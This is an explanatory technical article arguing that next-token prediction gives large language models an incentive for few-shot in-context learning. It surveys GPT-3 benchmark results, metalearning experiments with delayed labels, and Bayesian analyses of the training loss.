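# Next-token prediction as an incentive for few-shot learning in large language models

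## Next-token prediction and few-shot prompting

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. Its developers train it on this task, called next-token prediction, by running it over hundreds of billions of words and adjusting it to improve its predictions.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained to predict the next token, could often carry on a task correctly when its input began with a handful of worked examples. It needed no further training to do this. This ability is called few-shot learning, and researchers still disagree about why next-token prediction produces it. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and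 practice*, argue that next-token prediction itself rewards learning from a few examples.

### Tokens, weights, context and loss

Before a model can process a text, software splits it into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and in GPT-3's scheme it covers about 0.7 words on average. The model calculates predictions from a sequence of tokens using numbers called weights, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. Training adjusts the weights, and they stay fixed when people use the model. The context is the sequence of tokens the model has already processed when it makes a prediction. GPT-3 could take at most 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,400 words.

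The loss measures how bad a prediction was. It depends only on the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that came next, and it equals $-\log_2 p$, measured in bits. The loss is 0 bits when $p = 1$, 1 bit when $p = 1/2$, 2 bits when $p = 1/4$, and 10 bits when $p = 1/1{,}024$.

In the example sentence "The kettle boiled and the kettle whistled.", each word counts as one token, as does the full stop. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

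| Token that came | Probability the model gave it | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| kettle | 1/4,096 | 12 |
| boiled | 1/8 | 3 |
| and | 1/8 | 3 |
| the | 1/4 | 2 |
| kettle | 1/16 | 4 |
| whistled | 1/32 | 5 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The sentence costs 34 bits in all, an average of 4.25 bits per token. In symbols, for a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the total is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

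Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding their logarithms, so a total of 34 bits means that the model gave the whole sentence a probability of $2^{-34}$, about one in 17 billion. The first "kettle" contributes 12 bits and the second contributes 4. The weights are the same at both places, so the difference comes entirely from the context, which already includes the word "kettle" the second time.

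During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the loss on a batch of text, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens this way, in batches of 3.2 million.

Throughout training, the model reads the true text and never its own guesses. If it had given its highest probability to "dog" after "The", its next prediction would still start from "The kettle", because the training procedure puts the actual token into the context. Engineers call this teacher forcing. It speeds up training because the whole text is available in advance, so a transformer (the type of network behind GPT-3) can compute its predictions for every position in a window in a single pass, with each position cut off from the tokens that follow it. One pass over a full window gives about two thousand scored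 predictions, and the weights do not change during the pass. Irie and Lake base their argument on the fact that the correct answer to each prediction enters the model's context one step after the prediction.

Unlike in training, a model generating its own text adds each token it produces to the context, right or wrong, because there is no true text to replace it.

### Few-shot prompting and in-context learning

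Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model to make it perform a particular task. They collected thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples and continued training the model on them, which changed its weights. Brown and colleagues instead put examples into the model's input, the prompt, and let the model continue from there without changing its weights.

They distinguish three settings by the number of examples, or "shots". In the zero-shot setting the prompt holds only an instruction in plain language. The one-shot setting adds a single worked example. In the few-shot setting the prompt holds as many examples as fit into the context, usually between 10 and 100. One of their tasks asks the model to recover a word after someone has inserted a random punctuation mark or space between its letters. A prompt with three examples would look like this:

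```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
k.e!t/t l.e = kettle
g/a!r d.e!n = garden
w.i n!t/e r = winter
r e!c.i p r o.c a/l =
```

Completing this prompt is ordinary next-token prediction. The model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations after the last equals sign, and it has solved the problem if "reciprocal" is the most likely one.

Brown and colleagues describe the process as two nested loops. The outer loop is training, in which the weights change slowly over many texts and the model acquires a broad set of skills and pattern-recognition abilities. The inner loop, which they call "in-context learning", runs within a single sequence while the weights stay fixed. In this loop, the model uses those abilities to adapt to the task or recognise it. They call the two loops together metalearning, a term whose older history the next section covers, and they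 deliberately leave open whether the inner loop teaches the model anything new or only identifies a task from training. Their diagram of the loops shows training sequences in which a small sub-task repeats several times, but they warn that these sequences are not meant to represent the real training data, so the diagram is not evidence that such repetition is common.

"In-context learning" also has a broader definition. A post by the Stanford AI Lab notes that earlier work on language models used the term for the fact that a model predicts the next token better when it has more preceding text. The second "kettle" is an example, although nobody set the model a task. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also defines the term broadly, as adapting behaviour through activations, the temporary numbers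 that a network computes from its input, without updating the weights. What follows uses the broad sense, in which few-shot learning from a prompt is the special case where the context consists of examples.

### What the examples added

How much the examples helped depended heavily on the task. These are GPT-3's accuracies, in per cent, on four of the tests from 2020:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Examples in the few-shot prompt |
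|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing inserted symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | 100 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions, answered from memory) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 64 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science questions, multiple choice) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 50 |

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy on the symbol task rose from about one word in twelve to two in three. Its accuracy on WebQuestions nearly tripled, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the examples helped it adjust to questions, or a style of accepted answer, unlike most of its training data.

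LAMBADA shows the effect in the loss itself. The task asks for exactly one word, but nothing in the passage indicates that the sentence must end there, so a model that only continues the text also gives probability to longer continuations. The few-shot prompt recasts the task as filling in a blank, and the examples show that the answer is one word. GPT-3's perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, was 3.00 without examples and 1.92 with fifteen, so the loss on the final word fell from about 1.6 bits to 0.9. With a single example, the loss was slightly higher than with none, at about 1.7 bits, perhaps because one example is too few to reveal the pattern. Some of the few-shot gain may come from the new format, since the zero-shot prompt had no blank to fill.

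Fifty worked questions changed GPT-3's score on ARC Challenge by only a tenth of a point. There was plenty of room for improvement, since the best fine-tuned system of the time scored 78.5%. The researchers computed the probability that GPT-3 gave to each option as a continuation, instead of having it write an answer. They then corrected for how probable that option would be after a bare "Answer:" and took the option with the highest result.

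Examples can fail to help for more than one reason. On the Winograd schemas, which ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, GPT-3 scored 88.3% with no examples and 88.6% with several. That was already close to the best fine-tuned result of 90.1%, and 132 of the 273 schemas turned out to be in the training data, so the test is weak evidence of whether examples help. Examples can also make a task clear without enabling the model to do it. A person needs only one example to understand that the task is to spell a reversed word forwards, but GPT-3 scored 0.09% with no examples and 0.44% with a hundred. A token usually covers several letters, which makes letter-level tasks difficult for such a model.

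### Larger models and larger gains

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on the same number of tokens, from 125 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion. Subtracting the zero-shot score from the few-shot score gives the gain from examples, in percentage points:

| Task | 125 million | 2.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | +3.7 | +16.9 | +25.3 | +27.1 |
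| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | +2.8 | +11.0 | +15.7 | +6.9 |
| LAMBADA | −20.7 | +11.0 | +8.8 | +10.2 |
| ARC Challenge | −1.1 | +1.5 | +1.1 | +0.1 |

The GPT-3 paper's best-known result is that few-shot accuracy, averaged over 42 benchmarks, rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did. The symbol task fits this pattern well. Given a hundred examples, the smallest model solved 0.1% of the problems, the 13-billion-parameter model 27.3% and GPT-3 67.2%. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, repeated the finding and added that the behaviour had been mostly absent in GPT-2, a predecessor over a hundred times smaller. However, its chart comes from the GPT-3 paper, so it is not a second measurement.

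Results on individual tasks are less regular than the average, and Brown and colleagues warn against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. On LAMBADA, the smallest model lost half its accuracy when given examples. On TriviaQA, the gain from examples shrank between 13 and 175 billion weights because the larger model did much better without them (64.3%, against 41.8% for the smaller one). The gap between accuracy with and without examples therefore depends on both how well a model uses examples and how well it performs without them.

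These scores all come from one family of models from 2020. Developers have since tuned their models on large collections of written instructions. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, such models perform unseen tasks very well, so today a plain request is often enough. People still add examples when a format, labelling scheme or house style is easier to show than to describe. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also covers chain-of-thought prompting, in which each example shows the intermediate reasoning steps before its answer. Some tests of current models are few-shot problems by design. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Challenge, which is unrelated to the ARC science questions above, the solver sees a few demonstrations of an unfamiliar rule and must apply it to a new case.

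### The puzzle

GPT-3's developers did not train it specifically to learn from examples in its prompt. Filtered web pages made up about 60% of its training mix, and the rest was other web text, books and Wikipedia. The developers did not compile exercises with a few examples followed by a test question. The training objective weighted every token equally, so the answers in such passages got no extra weight. Researchers had built networks that learn from examples in their input well before 2020, but they had trained those networks for that purpose.

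The Stanford AI Lab post says, "The mystery is that the LM isn't trained to learn from examples." It concludes that there is "seemingly a mismatch" between training the model to predict the next token and what users then ask it to do.

The same post later uses "mismatch" for a different problem. A few-shot prompt strings together unrelated items, such as a sentence about a Finnish company's revenue followed by one about a football championship, and documents seldom read like that. This mismatch concerns the kind of text, while the earlier one concerns the objective, so solving one might not solve the other. The mismatch of objectives is the deeper puzzle, because if next-token prediction gave no incentive to learn from context, it would be hard to see why any choice of text should help. Irie and Lake deny that the mismatch of objectives exists.

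## The correct answer as a delayed input

Irie and Lake base their answer to the puzzle on the delay in the model's input, which supplies the correct token one step after each prediction. Metalearning researchers train systems on many learning problems so that the systems become better at learning new ones. By 2001, they were deliberately building the same delay into their data to obtain neural networks that learn from examples.

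Delayed error feedback means that a model receives the correct answer to its last prediction as part of its next input. Let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be a series of questions and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ their correct answers. At step $t$ the model receives the new question $x_t$ together with the previous answer $y_{t-1}$, and it has to predict $y_t$. Its prediction can draw on every earlier question and answer, plus the current question:

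$$p(y_t \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The model never has $y_t$ when it predicts $y_t$, and it always has it one step later.

### The gradient and the revealed token

During training, the correct answer has two separate effects. For example, the model gave the first "kettle" in the example sentence a probability of 1/4,096, a loss of 12 bits. That loss contributes to the gradient, which measures how each weight affects the loss and is used to update the weights after the batch. The token "kettle" also joins the context, where it can affect the prediction of "boiled" and every later token. The loss on the second "kettle" is lower because of the revealed tokens, since the weights had not yet changed.

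Gradient updates usually stop when training ends, but the model still receives revealed tokens whenever someone supplies text, such as the answers to the worked examples in a few-shot prompt. This feedback stops once the model writes its own continuation. Engineers can also continue the gradient updates after training. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) mentions a common method called dynamic evaluation, which uses each revealed token to keep adjusting a language model's weights during a test. GPT-3's few-shot results involved no such weight updates.

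The word "error" in the name is slightly misleading, since the model receives the correct answer and not a measure of how wrong it was. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) considered feeding their network its own error on the previous example, but chose to feed it the previous correct output instead. The two carry the same information for a network that still holds its last prediction. If it predicted 0.6 and the answer was 0.8, it can subtract to find the error of 0.2. With tokens, the answer carries more information than the loss. A loss of 12 bits shows that the model gave the right token a probability of 1/4,096, but many tokens may have had a probability that low, so the loss doesn't identify the right one.

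To use its error, a model must therefore calculate the error itself. It may not need the error, since it could instead store the question with its answer and look the pair up later. Whether trained language models calculate an error from the revealed token is an empirical question.

### Networks that learn functions with fixed weights

Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, wanted training to produce a learning method that nobody had designed by hand. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a set of internal numbers, the state, from each step to the next. Earlier research had shown that such a network can learn while its weights stay fixed, because the state can store information about the current problem. The weights then amount to a learning method, which ordinary gradient training improves. Younger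 and colleagues remark that a recurrent network with random weights is already a learning machine, though a very inefficient one.

Each training sequence came from a single mathematical function. At every step the network received new arguments for the function, together with the function's value for the previous arguments, and had to predict the new value. Without the previous value, it would have had no evidence about which function had generated the sequence. The researchers could not supply the current value, because the network could then have learned simply to copy it to the output. The loss penalised errors at every step, including the first few, when the network had hardly any evidence. According to Hochreiter and colleagues, this penalty forces the learning method to become faster and more exact.

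In metalearning, one such learning problem is called an episode. It usually has a set of examples to learn from and separate queries that test what the system learned. With delayed answers, each item is a query when it arrives and becomes an example one step later, when its answer is given.

Only one type of recurrent network succeeded, the long short-term memory or LSTM, whose memory cells can hold a value unchanged over many steps. These are its results:

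| Family of functions | Examples per function in training | Examples needed to learn a new function | Mean squared error per step on test functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Boolean functions of two arguments (all except XOR and its negation) | 64 | 6 | 0.038 |
| All 16 Boolean functions of two arguments | 256 | 6 | 0.0058 |
| Semi-linear functions (a weighted sum of two inputs, passed through an S-shaped curve) | 64 | 10 | 0.0008 |
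| Semi-linear functions | 1,000 | 50 | 0.0025 |
| Quadratic functions of two variables | 1,000 | 35 | 0.00068 |

The quadratic result is the most impressive, because the test functions were new and the network, with 5,373 weights, had trained on only 128 others. The network was still some way from the best possible learner, which would need only six well-chosen exact values to determine a quadratic in two variables, because such a function has six coefficients.

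Younger and colleagues give slightly different figures for some of these tasks. They also examined what the memory cells held. On the Boolean task, the cells encoded each of the sixteen functions as a four-digit binary code. The network in effect had a list of all the functions and used the examples to find the right one. Such a list is impossible on the semi-linear task, which has infinitely many functions. There the cells held three continuous values, matching the number of parameters that define each function. The same feedback format therefore produced something close to task recognition (identifying a task already known from training) on the Boolean task, and something closer to task learning (acquiring a rule the network did not already have) on the semi-linear task.

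The two semi-linear rows show how much sequence length matters. The network trained on sequences of 1,000 examples needed 50 examples to learn a new function, while the one trained on sequences of 64 needed 10. Hochreiter and colleagues explain that longer sequences reduce the pressure to get the first examples right, since the first ten steps make up about 16% of a sequence of 64 but only 1% of a sequence of 1,000. They add that the slower method is more exact, but their evidence is mixed. The network trained on longer sequences had a slightly lower maximum error after learning (0.05 against 0.07), but its average error per step was three times as high. The two networks also had different amounts of training.

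### Images with the previous image's label

*One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues, 2016) applied the format to handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of over 1,600 characters with only a few drawings of each. An episode was a series of 50 images drawn from five characters. The network received each image together with the correct label of the previous image, and had to predict the current image's label. The researchers reassigned the labels at random before each episode, so a character labeled 3 in one episode might be labeled 5 in the next, and storing its label in the weights was useless. To do well, the network had to keep each image in memory until its label arrived, store the two together, and retrieve the label when a similar image came up.

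When the network misclassifies the second drawing of a character, the gradient passes back through the calculation to the steps where the network stored the first drawing and its revealed label, and changes the weights so that the network stores such pairs better in future episodes. After 100,000 episodes, the researchers stopped changing the weights and tested the network on characters it had not seen. They described this as a test with no further learning. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference ICML found the phrase unclear and asked whether the network still wrote to its memory during the test, which it did.

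These are the accuracies in per cent, by how many times a character had appeared in the episode. Guessing at random would give 20%.

| Learner | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network (no memory of earlier images) | 24.4 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| LSTM | 24.4 | 49.5 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Network with external memory | 36.4 | 82.8 | 91.0 | 94.9 | 98.1 |
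| People | 34.5 | 57.3 | 70.1 | 81.4 | 92.4 |

The network with external memory reached 82.8% accuracy on the second appearance of a class, after seeing one labelled example. The human figures come from nine volunteers and are only a rough comparison. The feedforward network received the same delayed labels as the others but never improved, because it had no memory in which to hold an input until its label arrived.

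The 36.4% accuracy on first appearances looks odd, since nothing yet connects a new character to its label. Santoro and colleagues explain it as educated guessing. If an image resembles nothing in memory, its label is probably one that has not come up yet. A perfect guesser would be right one time in five on the first new character, one time in four on the next, and so on up to certainty on the fifth, which averages about 46%. The researchers later switched to random five-letter strings as labels, so that an episode could contain more characters. With 3,125 possible strings, educated guessing no longer helps. When they repeated the five-character test with these labels, accuracy fell to zero on the first appearance but was 69.5% on the second and 93.1% on the tenth, and those later figures can only come from the revealed labels.

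### Labels alongside the image or one step late

An alternative to delayed labels is what Irie and colleagues call the synchronous-label setting, in which the network receives each example image together with its label, then a final image without a label. It makes one prediction per episode, for that final image, whereas in the delayed-label setting it makes a prediction for every image.

Irie and colleagues used both settings to train networks that rewrite some of their own weights as they process input, following rules learned in training. These changing weights serve as a memory. Every network they used was harder to train with delayed labels. Many runs got stuck after learning only to give an unused label to a new character, and never learned from the feedback. A large enough batch size was the most important setting for avoiding this. The researchers do not explain the difficulty, but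 one likely cause is that the network must connect each label with the previous image while classifying a new one.

They did not compare the accuracy of the two formats on the same task. With synchronous labels, their self-modifying network scored 97.4% on Omniglot and 47.0% on Mini-ImageNet, a harder collection of colour photographs, after one example per class. With delayed labels, a second network scored 92.1% and 46.0% on second appearances. But the second network had to handle both collections in one stream, with differently prepared images, so the gap on Omniglot is weak evidence about the formats. The results do show that delayed labels can work and that training with them is less reliable.

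They do have an advantage that bears directly on few-shot learning. A network that makes only one prediction, after ten examples per class, gets no reward for having been good after one. Irie and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Accelerating Neural Self-Improvement via Bootstrapping*, ran into this problem on Mini-ImageNet with synchronous labels. They were testing an extra training signal, bootstrapping, which pushes a network to predict after a few examples what it would predict after more. These are the accuracies without it, in per cent, by the number of examples per class at test time:

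| Network | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | 15 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for 5 examples per class | 44.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Trained for 10 examples per class | 38.7 | 59.0 | 64.6 | 66.2 |

Both networks also had a training loss for predictions after 15 examples. The network trained for 10 examples gained at most a point with many examples and lost six points with one. A network trained specifically for one example reaches about 47%. Bootstrapping closed most of the gap, raising the weaker network to 44.0%.

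Irie and Schmidhuber suggest that training with delayed labels might change this pattern, but they did not test the idea. It is plausible because a loss at every step covers predictions after no examples, one example, two examples and so on. The semi-linear experiment from 2001 is a reason for caution, because its loss also covered every step and the network still learned new functions more slowly when its training sequences were long.

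### The same format in text

Irie and Schmidhuber also observe in their introduction that language modelling already has delayed feedback. In ordinary text, each token is both the correct answer for the previous prediction and the newest input for the next one. When "kettle" follows "The", it is the correct answer for the prediction the model has just made, and it joins the context from which the model must predict "boiled". In the notation above, $y_t$ is the token $x_{t+1}$, so the formula for a prediction reduces to $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$, the quantity that a language model's loss measures.

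| | Hochreiter and colleagues | Santoro and colleagues | Next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New question | Arguments of a function | Image | The text so far |
| Delayed answer | Previous value | Previous label | Latest token |
| Predictions that count in the loss | All | All | All |
| What keeps the weights from holding the answer | Many different functions | Shuffled labels | Nothing in the format |
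| Start of a new problem | Researchers reset the network | Researchers clear the memory | No fixed marker within a document |

Irie and Lake build a general argument on this similarity. Their paper, dated October 2024 and last revised in August 2025, has also appeared as a peer-reviewed review article. It starts from what they call the Problem of Incentive and Practice. Critics have long said that neural networks cannot do certain things that people do easily, such as learning a concept from one example. Irie and Lake reply that the loss in conventional training did not measure these abilities, so the networks had no incentive to develop them and no chance to practise them.

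Their clearest example is forgetting. Suppose a network learns to classify animals and then trains on written characters, with no animals in the data. The loss in the second stage measures only performance on characters, so forgetting the animals does not increase it. Designers have tried to prevent forgetting indirectly, for example by adding a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the earlier task. Metalearning instead makes the loss measure directly whether the network remembers. The researcher builds many episodes in which the network sees examples of one task, then examples of another, and is then tested on both. Forgetting the first task now increases the loss, so each episode helps train the network to retain it.

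In their notation, an episode consists of demonstrations $S$, queries $X$ and target answers $Y$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise $p_\theta(Y \mid S, X)$. To obtain few-shot learning, they use a few labelled examples per class as demonstrations and change the labels from episode to episode.

This formula counts only the answers to the queries, as in the synchronous-label setting. Next-token prediction counts every token, and in that respect is closer to the experiments of 2001 and 2016. Irie and Lake describe next-token prediction as sequence processing in which the correct label arrives one step late, and conclude that this creates "a natural incentive for learning as soon as each input becomes available". They call such learning the essence of few-shot learning. On their account, a large language model needs no hand-made episodes because its training text contains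 implicit ones.

They make the claim cautiously, saying that next-token prediction "can" provide the incentive and that the abilities of language models are "likely" connected with it. Their paper is a review with a conceptual argument, and it reports no experiment testing how changes to the feedback a language model receives affect few-shot learning.

### Five premises

The argument from delayed feedback to GPT-3's behaviour depends on five premises. Irie and Lake do not list them separately, but each can be false while the others are true.

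1. Format: in next-token prediction, the correct answer to each prediction reaches the model as an input one step later, as it does in the metalearning experiments.
2. Incentive: a model that uses each revealed token to improve its later predictions has a lower loss than a model that does not. This is a property of the training objective, and holds or fails whether or not training ever finds such a model.
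3. Data: training text often contains things that a model can predict better from the context than from its weights alone. If it did not, the incentive would exist on paper and the model would get no practice.
4. Mechanism: training does find a model that learns from revealed tokens, and something inside the model carries this out.
5. Transfer: an ability that developed on ordinary documents also works on few-shot prompts, which few documents resemble.

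Irie and Lake themselves cast doubt on the transfer premise by listing, among the limitations of metalearning, that the systems it produces generalise poorly to problems very different from the training episodes. The format premise looks like the safest of the five. In one sense it cannot fail, because teacher forcing places the actual token in the context after every prediction, whatever the text is about, and the definition of delayed error feedback requires nothing more.

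### Text without marked labels or boundaries

The comparison with metalearning can fail because Santoro and colleagues gave their network each label through a separate set of inputs, so the network never had to work out which numbers were labels. A language model receives one stream of tokens and has to infer from the text itself which earlier tokens an answer depends on. For example, "kettle" may be the solution to a scrambled word or just part of a story. Equals signs, line breaks and the word "Answer:" help, because they are also tokens and a model can learn what usually follows them. Putting answers in the same stream as other text makes the learning problem harder but doesn't change when the answers arrive.

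The one-step delay also applies only to the next token, which may not be the answer a human reader has in mind. If a textbook prints its solutions at the back, the model still receives the correct next token at every step, but the solution to an exercise comes many pages later, perhaps after the exercise has dropped out of the context. In other documents, such as a bilingual word list or a page of questions and answers, each solution directly follows its problem, as in a few-shot prompt. The data premise includes an assumption about how common such passages are.

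Text also has less definite answers than an Omniglot episode, where every image has one correct label. "The kettle boiled and the kettle" could continue in many reasonable ways. If the next word is "whistled", the model learns which continuation this writer chose, but a high loss on that word does not show that the model's probabilities were poor. A single revealed token is therefore weaker evidence than a label. The number of tokens partly compensates for this, since a full GPT-3 window contains about two thousand revealed tokens, while Santoro and colleagues' episodes had 50 labels.

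Language models have an easier task in one respect. A recurrent network has to keep the question in its state until the answer arrives, which is difficult, as the failures of the feedforward network and most recurrent networks in 2001 show. Irie and Lake point out that a standard transformer stores its earlier inputs automatically. A scrambled word is therefore still in the context when its answer arrives.

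The 2001 experiments cannot show whether a learner needs to be told where one learning problem ends and the next begins, because the researchers reset the network after each sequence. Santoro and colleagues tested this by no longer clearing the memory between episodes. With five characters per episode, the network learned much more slowly and its accuracy never made the usual sudden jump. With ten characters and episodes of 75 images, it did about as well as before. The researchers could not explain the difference.

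Irie and colleagues also changed the task mid-stream, from Omniglot characters to Mini-ImageNet photographs, without any explicit signal. They had varied the length of each part during training, so the network could not rely on the switch coming at a fixed step. Accuracy dropped at the switch and then recovered, from 20.9% on the first photograph of a class to 46.0% on the second and 58.0% on the tenth. However, photographs look very different from handwritten characters, so the network could detect the change from the images alone.

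None of these experiments used text, but together they suggest that unmarked boundaries can slow learning without preventing it. Remembering old information may also do less harm in text. When Santoro and colleagues left old labels in memory, all of them were misleading because the labels had changed. In a document, the names and topics of earlier pages usually still apply.

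## Why the training loss rewards learning early

The training loss counts every prediction in a text, including those a model makes before it has found a pattern, so a model can lower its loss by finding the pattern sooner.

### The loss as a sum over positions

The loss on a text of $T$ tokens is the sum of $-\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over all positions $t$, where $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before position $t$. No term can be negative, because a probability is at most 1, so good predictions later in the text cannot cancel earlier losses. A model that learns a pattern on page three may predict page four perfectly, at 0 bits per token, but its losses on the first two pages stay in the sum. Two models that predict the end of a document equally well can therefore have very different losses, and the one that learned sooner has the lower loss.

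For example, suppose a document uses four invented words five times each, and gives the meaning after every use, as in "the dax (river) was cold". The writer picked each word's meaning independently and uniformly at random from the same eight possibilities, and never changes it. The model has to predict a meaning 20 times. Without any information about a word, the best it can do is give each meaning a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits. The table shows the total loss for all four words and leaves out the rest of the text, where every learner has the same loss.

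| Learner | 1st use | 2nd use | 3rd use | 4th use | 5th use | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the context | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Learns a word after three exposures | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Learns a word after one exposure | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Learning after one exposure instead of three lowers the total loss by 24 bits. If only the fifth use counted, both learners would have a loss of 0, and training would not favor the faster one. Metalearning with a single query after a fixed number of examples has this weakness, as the Mini-ImageNet results above suggest. No learner can get its total loss below 12 bits on average, because nothing reveals a word's meaning before its first use.

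Learning faster saves the same total number of bits however long the document is, so the saving per prediction shrinks as the document grows. If each word came up 50 times, the faster learner would still save 24 bits, but over 200 predictions that is 0.12 bits per prediction instead of 1.2. Hochreiter and colleagues used the same effect to explain why their network learned more slowly on long training sequences.

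### A coin of unknown bias

One exposure is enough to fully learn an invented word, but most evidence is weaker. Suppose a document records the tosses of one coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the best probability to assign to heads on the next toss is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. If the first toss lands heads, the best probability for heads on the second is 2/3.

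Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, derive the expected loss of this predictor. When every bias is equally likely, every number of heads from 0 to $n$ is equally likely too, so the expected loss on the next toss is a plain average:

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{k=0}^{n} B\!\left(\frac{k+1}{n+2}\right), \qquad B(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

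Here $B(q)$ is the average loss on a toss that comes up heads with probability $q$, for a predictor that knows $q$.

| Toss | Possible predictions for heads | Expected loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | 1.000 |
| 2nd | 1/3, 2/3 | 0.918 |
| 3rd | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 0.874 |
| 4th | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 | 0.846 |
| 5th | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 | 0.827 |

The loss keeps falling towards 0.721 bits, the average for someone who knows each coin's bias from the start. It cannot fall further because most coins are partly unpredictable even when their bias is known. The excess over 0.721 roughly halves each time the number of observed tosses doubles, from 0.056 bits after ten tosses to 0.031 after twenty.

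A model also has a higher expected loss if it changes its predictions too much in response to weak evidence. After one head, a model that gave heads a probability of 99% would have an expected loss of about 2.2 bits on the next toss, compared with 1 bit if it ignored the first toss. The objective therefore rewards a model for changing its predictions by the right amount, which is small when the evidence is weak.

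Even the right amount is right only on average over all the coins. On a fair coin, the best predictor does worse at first than a model that always predicts 50%. Its expected loss rises from 1 bit on the first toss to about 1.10 on the third, then slowly falls back. The loss rises because any early run of heads or tails looks like evidence of bias. Riechers and colleagues found the same early rise in transformers they had trained on coins with many different biases and then tested on a fair one. A higher loss after a few examples therefore does not prove that a model has failed to learn from context. The model may have learned correctly for the mixture of texts it trained on, but then been tested on an unrepresentative text.

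### The predictor with the lowest expected loss

The codebook and the coin are cases of a general rule. Suppose that each text comes from some source $s$, such as a particular codebook or a coin with a particular bias, and that source $s$ occurs with probability $P(s)$. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, show that the predictor with the lowest expected loss averages the predictions of all possible sources, weighted by how probable each source is given the text so far:

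$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_s P(s \mid x_{<t})\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, s), \qquad P(s \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(s)\, p(x_{<t} \mid s).$$

The formula on the right is Bayes' rule. A source gains weight when it gave the observed tokens a high probability and loses weight otherwise. In the codebook example there are $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible codebooks, which start with equal weight. The first "dax (river)" leaves 512 of them. The first uses of the other words reduce the number to 64, then 8, then 1, after which the predictor makes no more errors.

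Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, give a short proof that no other predictor does better. If a model uses probabilities $q$ where the weighted average gives $p$, its expected loss rises by

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The overconfident model in the coin example pays a divergence of 1.31 bits on top of the unavoidable 0.918, which gives the total of 2.2. Since the proof applies separately to each position, a model cannot make up for a poor prediction in one place with a better one elsewhere.

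This best predictor does not know the source in advance, but its ignorance costs surprisingly little. Let $s^*$ be the true source. The probability that the average gives to a whole text includes the true source's share:

$$p(x_{1:T}) = \sum_s P(s)\, p(x_{1:T} \mid s) \;\ge\; P(s^*)\, p(x_{1:T} \mid s^*).$$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns this into a bound on the loss:

$$L_{\text{average}} \;\le\; L_{\text{true source}} + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(s^*)}.$$

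The extra loss over the whole text is at most $\log_2 (1/P(s^*))$ bits, regardless of the text's length, so doubling the length halves the bound on the average extra loss per token. For the codebook, the bound is $\log_2 4{,}096 = 12$ bits, which is exactly the fastest learner's extra loss. The bound also helps explain how a few examples can be enough. If a text could come from any of a million equally common sources, identifying the right one adds at most 20 bits of loss.

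Small experiments suggest that training can produce such a predictor. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM on coin tosses and found that it matched the Bayesian predictor. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues extended the comparison to several prediction tasks and to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Their trained networks behaved like the Bayes-optimal agents and had a similar computational structure.

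### What more training cannot remove

Jeon and colleagues also split the best achievable loss into parts, which makes it possible to separate what a model can store in its weights from what it can only learn in context. For a single text, the average loss per token is

$$\frac{H(X \mid s)}{T} + \frac{I(X; s)}{T}.$$

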